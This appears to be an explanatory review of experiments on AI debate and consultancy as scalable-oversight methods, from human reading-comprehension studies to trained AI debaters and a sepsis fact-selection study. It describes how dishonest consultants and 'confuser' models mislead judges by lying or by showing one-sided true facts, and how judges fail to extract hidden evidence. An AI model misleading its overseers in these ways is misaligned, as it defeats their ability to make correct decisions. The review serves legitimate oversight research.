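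Researchers call the one-sided arrangement *consultancy*. The judge has to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question. The consultant has information the judge lacks, usually from a story that only the consultant has read. The researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, but not whether it is right, and can ask questions before deciding. In a debate, a second expert with the same knowledge defends the other answer. Accuracy is the share of questions that judges get right, so guessing scores about 50%.

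A judge who believed every consultant would also score 50%. To do better, the judge must tell good cases from bad ones, as an engineer must with a one-sided diary. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), ordinary use of AI often has the same structure, because a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Some studies have no consultant and instead compare judges who see a debate with judges who get no arguments. This is a different question, because debate might beat a biased consultant and still be no better than giving the judge no arguments.

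### Debates between people

The studies with human writers are closest to Kosoy's proposal because people wrote all the arguments. But the judges had not read the stories, so they could have written these arguments only on the generous reading of her limit, which allows them plenty of time.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the full story. They saw only the story on some questions, the story and both sides' quotations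 on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on the rest.

The quotations raised judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. On about half the questions, hurried readers had fallen for the wrong answer and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. Judges got these right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

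Perhaps the arguments failed because neither writer could answer the other. To test this, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per decision and could abstain. With the quotations alone, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. With the arguments and counterarguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the error rates were 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them. None of these differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

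The extra reading also took time. In the pilot, the better judges needed a median of 73 seconds to decide after the first round and another 56 seconds after the second.

Neither study included a consultancy, so neither can show whether an opponent improves on one-sided advice. Their baseline was also strong. The quotations came from writers on opposite sides, so even judges who saw no arguments saw the evidence each side found most useful. The evidence an opponent brings up may matter more than the prose around it. If so, the engineer would get most of the benefit of a debate just from seeing the flood records.

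*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did include consultancies. It used especially hard questions from the same collection, and its judges saw only the short passages of the story that the experts quoted. Nineteen people took part as experts and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. An expert could write 750 characters per turn in a debate and 1,500 in a consultancy, so judges had the same amount to read per round in both. The software marked genuine quotations, so experts couldn't invent them, but they were otherwise free to lie. The judge decided when to end each debate or consultancy. The study also tested GPT-4 in the expert roles.

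| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was more accurate than consultancy. Debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence.

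Judges gave each answer a probability, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges in human consultancies scored lower than that on average, despite being right 74% of the time, because confident mistakes lower the score sharply. For example, a judge who is always 95% sure and is right 74% of the time averages about −1.18 before any penalty for extra rounds.

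The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers introduced consultancies in June 2023, after months of debates, and the group of participants changed over that time. When they controlled for who was judging, the difference was still barely significant (p = 0.049).

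Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. Their judges could not skim the story and could question the debaters. Their debates could also always continue for another round, so a debater had to expect an opponent to challenge any lie.

The choice of baseline seems at least as important. Michael and colleagues compared debate with hearing from one biased expert, while Parrish and colleagues compared it with seeing the story and both sides' quotations. Both results could be right, because an opponent may help a lot when the judge has no other way to get the evidence but very little when the judge already has it. An engineer with an unfamiliar plan is probably more like the judges in Michael and colleagues' study.

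### What the judges missed

When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer.

Michael and colleagues recorded one or more causes for each wrong decision. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, or about one in seven of all the human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This resembles the failure Kosoy described, although these consultants could also lie.

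Judges learned to look for what was missing by asking for evidence against the other answer, requesting quotations from parts of the story that the consultant had skipped, and describing the opposing case themselves to see how the consultant reacted. Consultants learned to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other side. Even a skilled questioner needs some idea of what to ask about, so an engineer who never thinks of water would not ask about floods.

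In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. This was the most common problem, even though these debaters had read the whole story and wanted to win. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other, and in 8% the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. A similar rule could stop an engineer from approving a reactor straight after reading the case for it. There were only about 25 mistakes in each format, so these percentages are rough.

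Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2023) reported that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, even after months of practice. Bowman saw no easy way to fix this. Debate would be better than consultancy but still far from safe enough if one approved plan in fifteen led to irreversible damage.

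### AI debaters

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no measurable advantage, apparently because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues think that catching it in a clumsy lie may have given judges a strong clue, which they didn't get from an honest consultant. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and it seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments.

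Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. If this pattern holds, an opponent will become more valuable as AIs become more persuasive. But the pattern comes from comparing only two kinds of expert, and GPT-4 differed from the human debaters in more than skill. Its training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at defending wrong answers.

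A later paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found a clearer benefit with AI debaters. It again used questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate beat consultancy for every judge tested, human or AI. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% with no expert, and the weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

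Debate is unusually well suited to questions about a text the judge cannot see, because a debater can often settle a dispute by quoting a line from it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and problems that combine text with images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks, according to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A dispute about a reactor would probably involve both kinds of problem. The opponent could easily show the engineer the flood records, but the engineer would still have to work out what they imply for the foundations.

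Most judges in the story experiments started with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from 2025, tested claims about COVID-19 and climate change on people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue were 4% to 10% more accurate than those who heard from one. The gain reached 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs judging COVID-19 claims. Debate helped sceptics who had at first misjudged a claim less; they improved by 4.7%. An engineer who has always dismissed flood warnings may likewise need more than one good reply from an opponent to change their mind.

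### Training against an opponent

An opponent can tell the judge things that the first adviser left out, and it can change what the first adviser learns to say during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes an experiment that separates these two effects. Some models trained to win debates and others trained as consultants. Each then wrote a single argument, with no chance to reply, and the judge read one argument for each answer. Researchers call this format *double consultancy* when consultants write the arguments.

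At that point the two formats are identical, because the judge reads two independent arguments in both. Judges were equally accurate with either kind of model before the models were trained, but afterwards they were more accurate with the models that had learned to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* concludes that aiming to win a debate encourages behaviour that helps the judge find the right answer.

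This gives some support to Kosoy's remedy of training a model against an opponent and then letting it write both sides by itself. But the judges in the experiment still read a case for each answer, so the result does not show that a debate-trained model would give balanced advice on its own.

Bowman described early training runs with a similar one-essay format, in which the judge was also an AI. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate. By the end, the debaters had gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to beating an untrained debater about 64% of the time.

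### An adviser that chooses its own side

In consultancy experiments, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, but a good AI would be wrong much less often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is, since the consultant sometimes has to defend an answer it would not have given.

In the human results, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. If consultants could choose their own side and judges reacted to them in the same way, consultants who chose correctly about 86% of the time would bring judges to 84% accuracy, the same as debate. If consultants chose correctly more often than that, consultancy would do better than debate on average.

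Judges' accuracy would fall to 60% if the consultant always chose the wrong answer. The case for adding an opponent is therefore much stronger for a designer who worries about what happens when the AI is wrong than for one who cares about average accuracy. Kosoy is in the first group because she is concerned with traps.

*Open consultancy* defends letting an untrusted AI choose its side, and argues that this can even beat debate when the AI is unsure which answer the judge would find more convincing. But if the judge cannot tell a good justification from a bad one, an AI that wants the judge to be wrong will succeed every time, while a consultant assigned a side at random would mislead the judge only half the time.

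Assigning consultants a side may also make them less dangerous. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect that its title describes. If an AI argues less well for an answer it thinks is wrong, judges will catch it more easily than they would an AI that sincerely but wrongly believes the river site is safe. The experiments could then underestimate the harm that an honestly mistaken adviser does.

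### Does debate work yet?

In early 2025, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in an online discussion that debate "doesn't work yet". He thought it more likely than not that researchers would show decent results in some area by the end of that year, though possibly only on a toy problem. He considered the models' limited ability a key bottleneck, perhaps the only one.

Another participant guessed that if debate improved the feedback AIs get in training, developers would adopt it without any push from safety researchers. Shah weakly disagreed. He expected that getting the benefit would depend on many fiddly design decisions, and that testing them would be slow because training several AIs against one another is expensive and difficult.

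Studies from 2026 have mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used problems with checkable answers to test whether a weaker judge can tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. It found that debate helps.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs that disagree try to resolve it together instead of each trying to win. This collaborative method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Weaker judges consistently did better with it, while debate worked well for stronger judges. In one condition, the judge did best by reading two independent answers, with no exchange between the AIs.

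An engineer reviewing an unfamiliar plan is a weak judge, so this result counts against debate. But the AIs in that study disagreed because they had made different mistakes, and nobody had told either to mislead the judge. Two AIs that were both trying to hide the flood records could resolve their disagreements without mentioning those records.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after they heard the arguments. Debate improved people's accuracy, and less confident judges gained more. Consultancy made no real difference, with 51.25% of answers correct before and 48.75% after.

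The results for AI judges were less consistent. In one version of the test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help them with.

Kosoy's advisor is a person, so the results with human judges matter most for her proposal, and they favour debate over one-sided advice. The results with AI judges matter for training, because developers cannot pay people to judge every practice debate and would have to use AI judges for most of them. If debate made an AI judge less accurate, the judge would reward the wrong debaters, and the human advisor would later have to rely on debaters trained with those rewards.

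### Choosing which true facts to show

The consultants who misled judges in the story experiments could lie as well as omit facts. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) ran an experiment in which an AI could choose which facts from a patient's record to reveal but could not alter them, so it could not lie. The records came from 18,585 hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection damages the organs. Each record contained 44 facts, such as heart rate and age, for each point in the patient's treatment.

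The judge was a small neural network that saw only six facts and chose which of two treatments was better justified. Sukovic and Radanovic trained it to prefer the treatment the doctor had given over a randomly chosen alternative. With six random facts, it picked the doctor's treatment 65% of the time. When an AI chose six facts in favour of that treatment, the judge's accuracy rose to nearly 90%. It made little difference whether the AI had trained alone to persuade the judge or in debates against an opponent.

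The difference appeared when the AIs faced an opponent. Sukovic and Radanovic trained further AIs, which they called confusers, to reveal facts that favoured the other treatment. When the AI that had trained alone revealed three facts and a confuser then revealed three more, the judge's accuracy fell to 38%, worse than tossing a coin. Accuracy stayed at about 85% when the debate-trained AIs took turns with their own confusers, with each side revealing three facts.

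Sukovic and Radanovic also let an AI that had trained alone take turns with a confuser. It did even worse than when it had to reveal all its facts first, because it had never learned to deal with an opponent. So going first was not the only reason it had lost.

The AI that trained alone defended the *right* treatment with true facts, and its case was about as convincing as those of the debate-trained AIs until the confuser replied. So a reader who sees only one side cannot tell from how persuasive a case is whether it would survive a rebuttal. Ten reasons for a good river site might convince the engineer today but no longer do so next week, when a colleague mentions three real drawbacks. Training against an opponent taught the AIs to choose facts that would still be convincing after a rebuttal.

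The confuser's success also shows that a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead a judge. The confuser revealed only three true facts and led the judge to the wrong treatment in most cases, even though the judge had already seen three facts chosen to support the right one.

A small neural network is a poor stand-in for a human advisor because it cannot become suspicious or ask for a fact that nobody has shown it. The doctor's choice is also an imperfect measure of the right treatment. The experiment shows how strongly the choice of true facts can affect a judge, but not how strongly it would affect a person.

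### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested an AI under Kosoy's limit, with or without an opponent. The experiments on one-sided legal arguments described earlier came close in one respect, because readers could have written the missing arguments themselves. But people wrote the arguments in advance, and no AI searched for the selection that would mislead a reader most.

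A direct test would need decisions that take careful thought and have known answers, such as decisions about old engineering projects unfamiliar to the participants. A first group of engineers would spend several days on each project without AI, writing down every consideration they could find for and against it. Their combined lists would approximate the set of arguments an engineer could write given plenty of time.

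A second group with similar training would then read what the AIs wrote and decide whether to approve each project. The AIs would argue under four conditions.

| | One AI arguing for one side | Two AIs arguing for opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Only considerations from the engineers' lists | Kosoy's limit alone | Kosoy's limit with an opponent |
| Any true consideration | Ordinary one-sided advice without lies | Ordinary debate without lies |

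The researchers would check every claim, so that the AIs could mislead only by choosing what to include. They would also give each condition the same total length, since the amount an AI says seems to explain much of its persuasive power. A lone AI would argue for the wrong decision half the time. Another group of engineers would decide without AI advice, to show whether any of the conditions improves on having none. One more group could read a case for each side, both written by a single AI, to test Kosoy's own remedy.

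If her objection is right, a lone AI under the limit will mislead engineers nearly as often as one without it, and adding an opponent will prevent most of those mistakes. If the limited AI misleads far fewer engineers, the limit protects them more than she thought.

Some projects should have a fatal flaw that nobody in the first group found, like the corrosion in the cooling pipes. Only the debaters without the limit could mention it, so the difference in accuracy on these projects would measure how much protection the limit removes.

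This would take more data than most existing studies collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84%, researchers would need about 260 decisions in each condition. The main human study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Confident mistakes matter more for traps and are harder to rule out. To be 95% sure that engineers confidently approve a disastrous plan less than once in a thousand decisions, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 decisions without one such approval.
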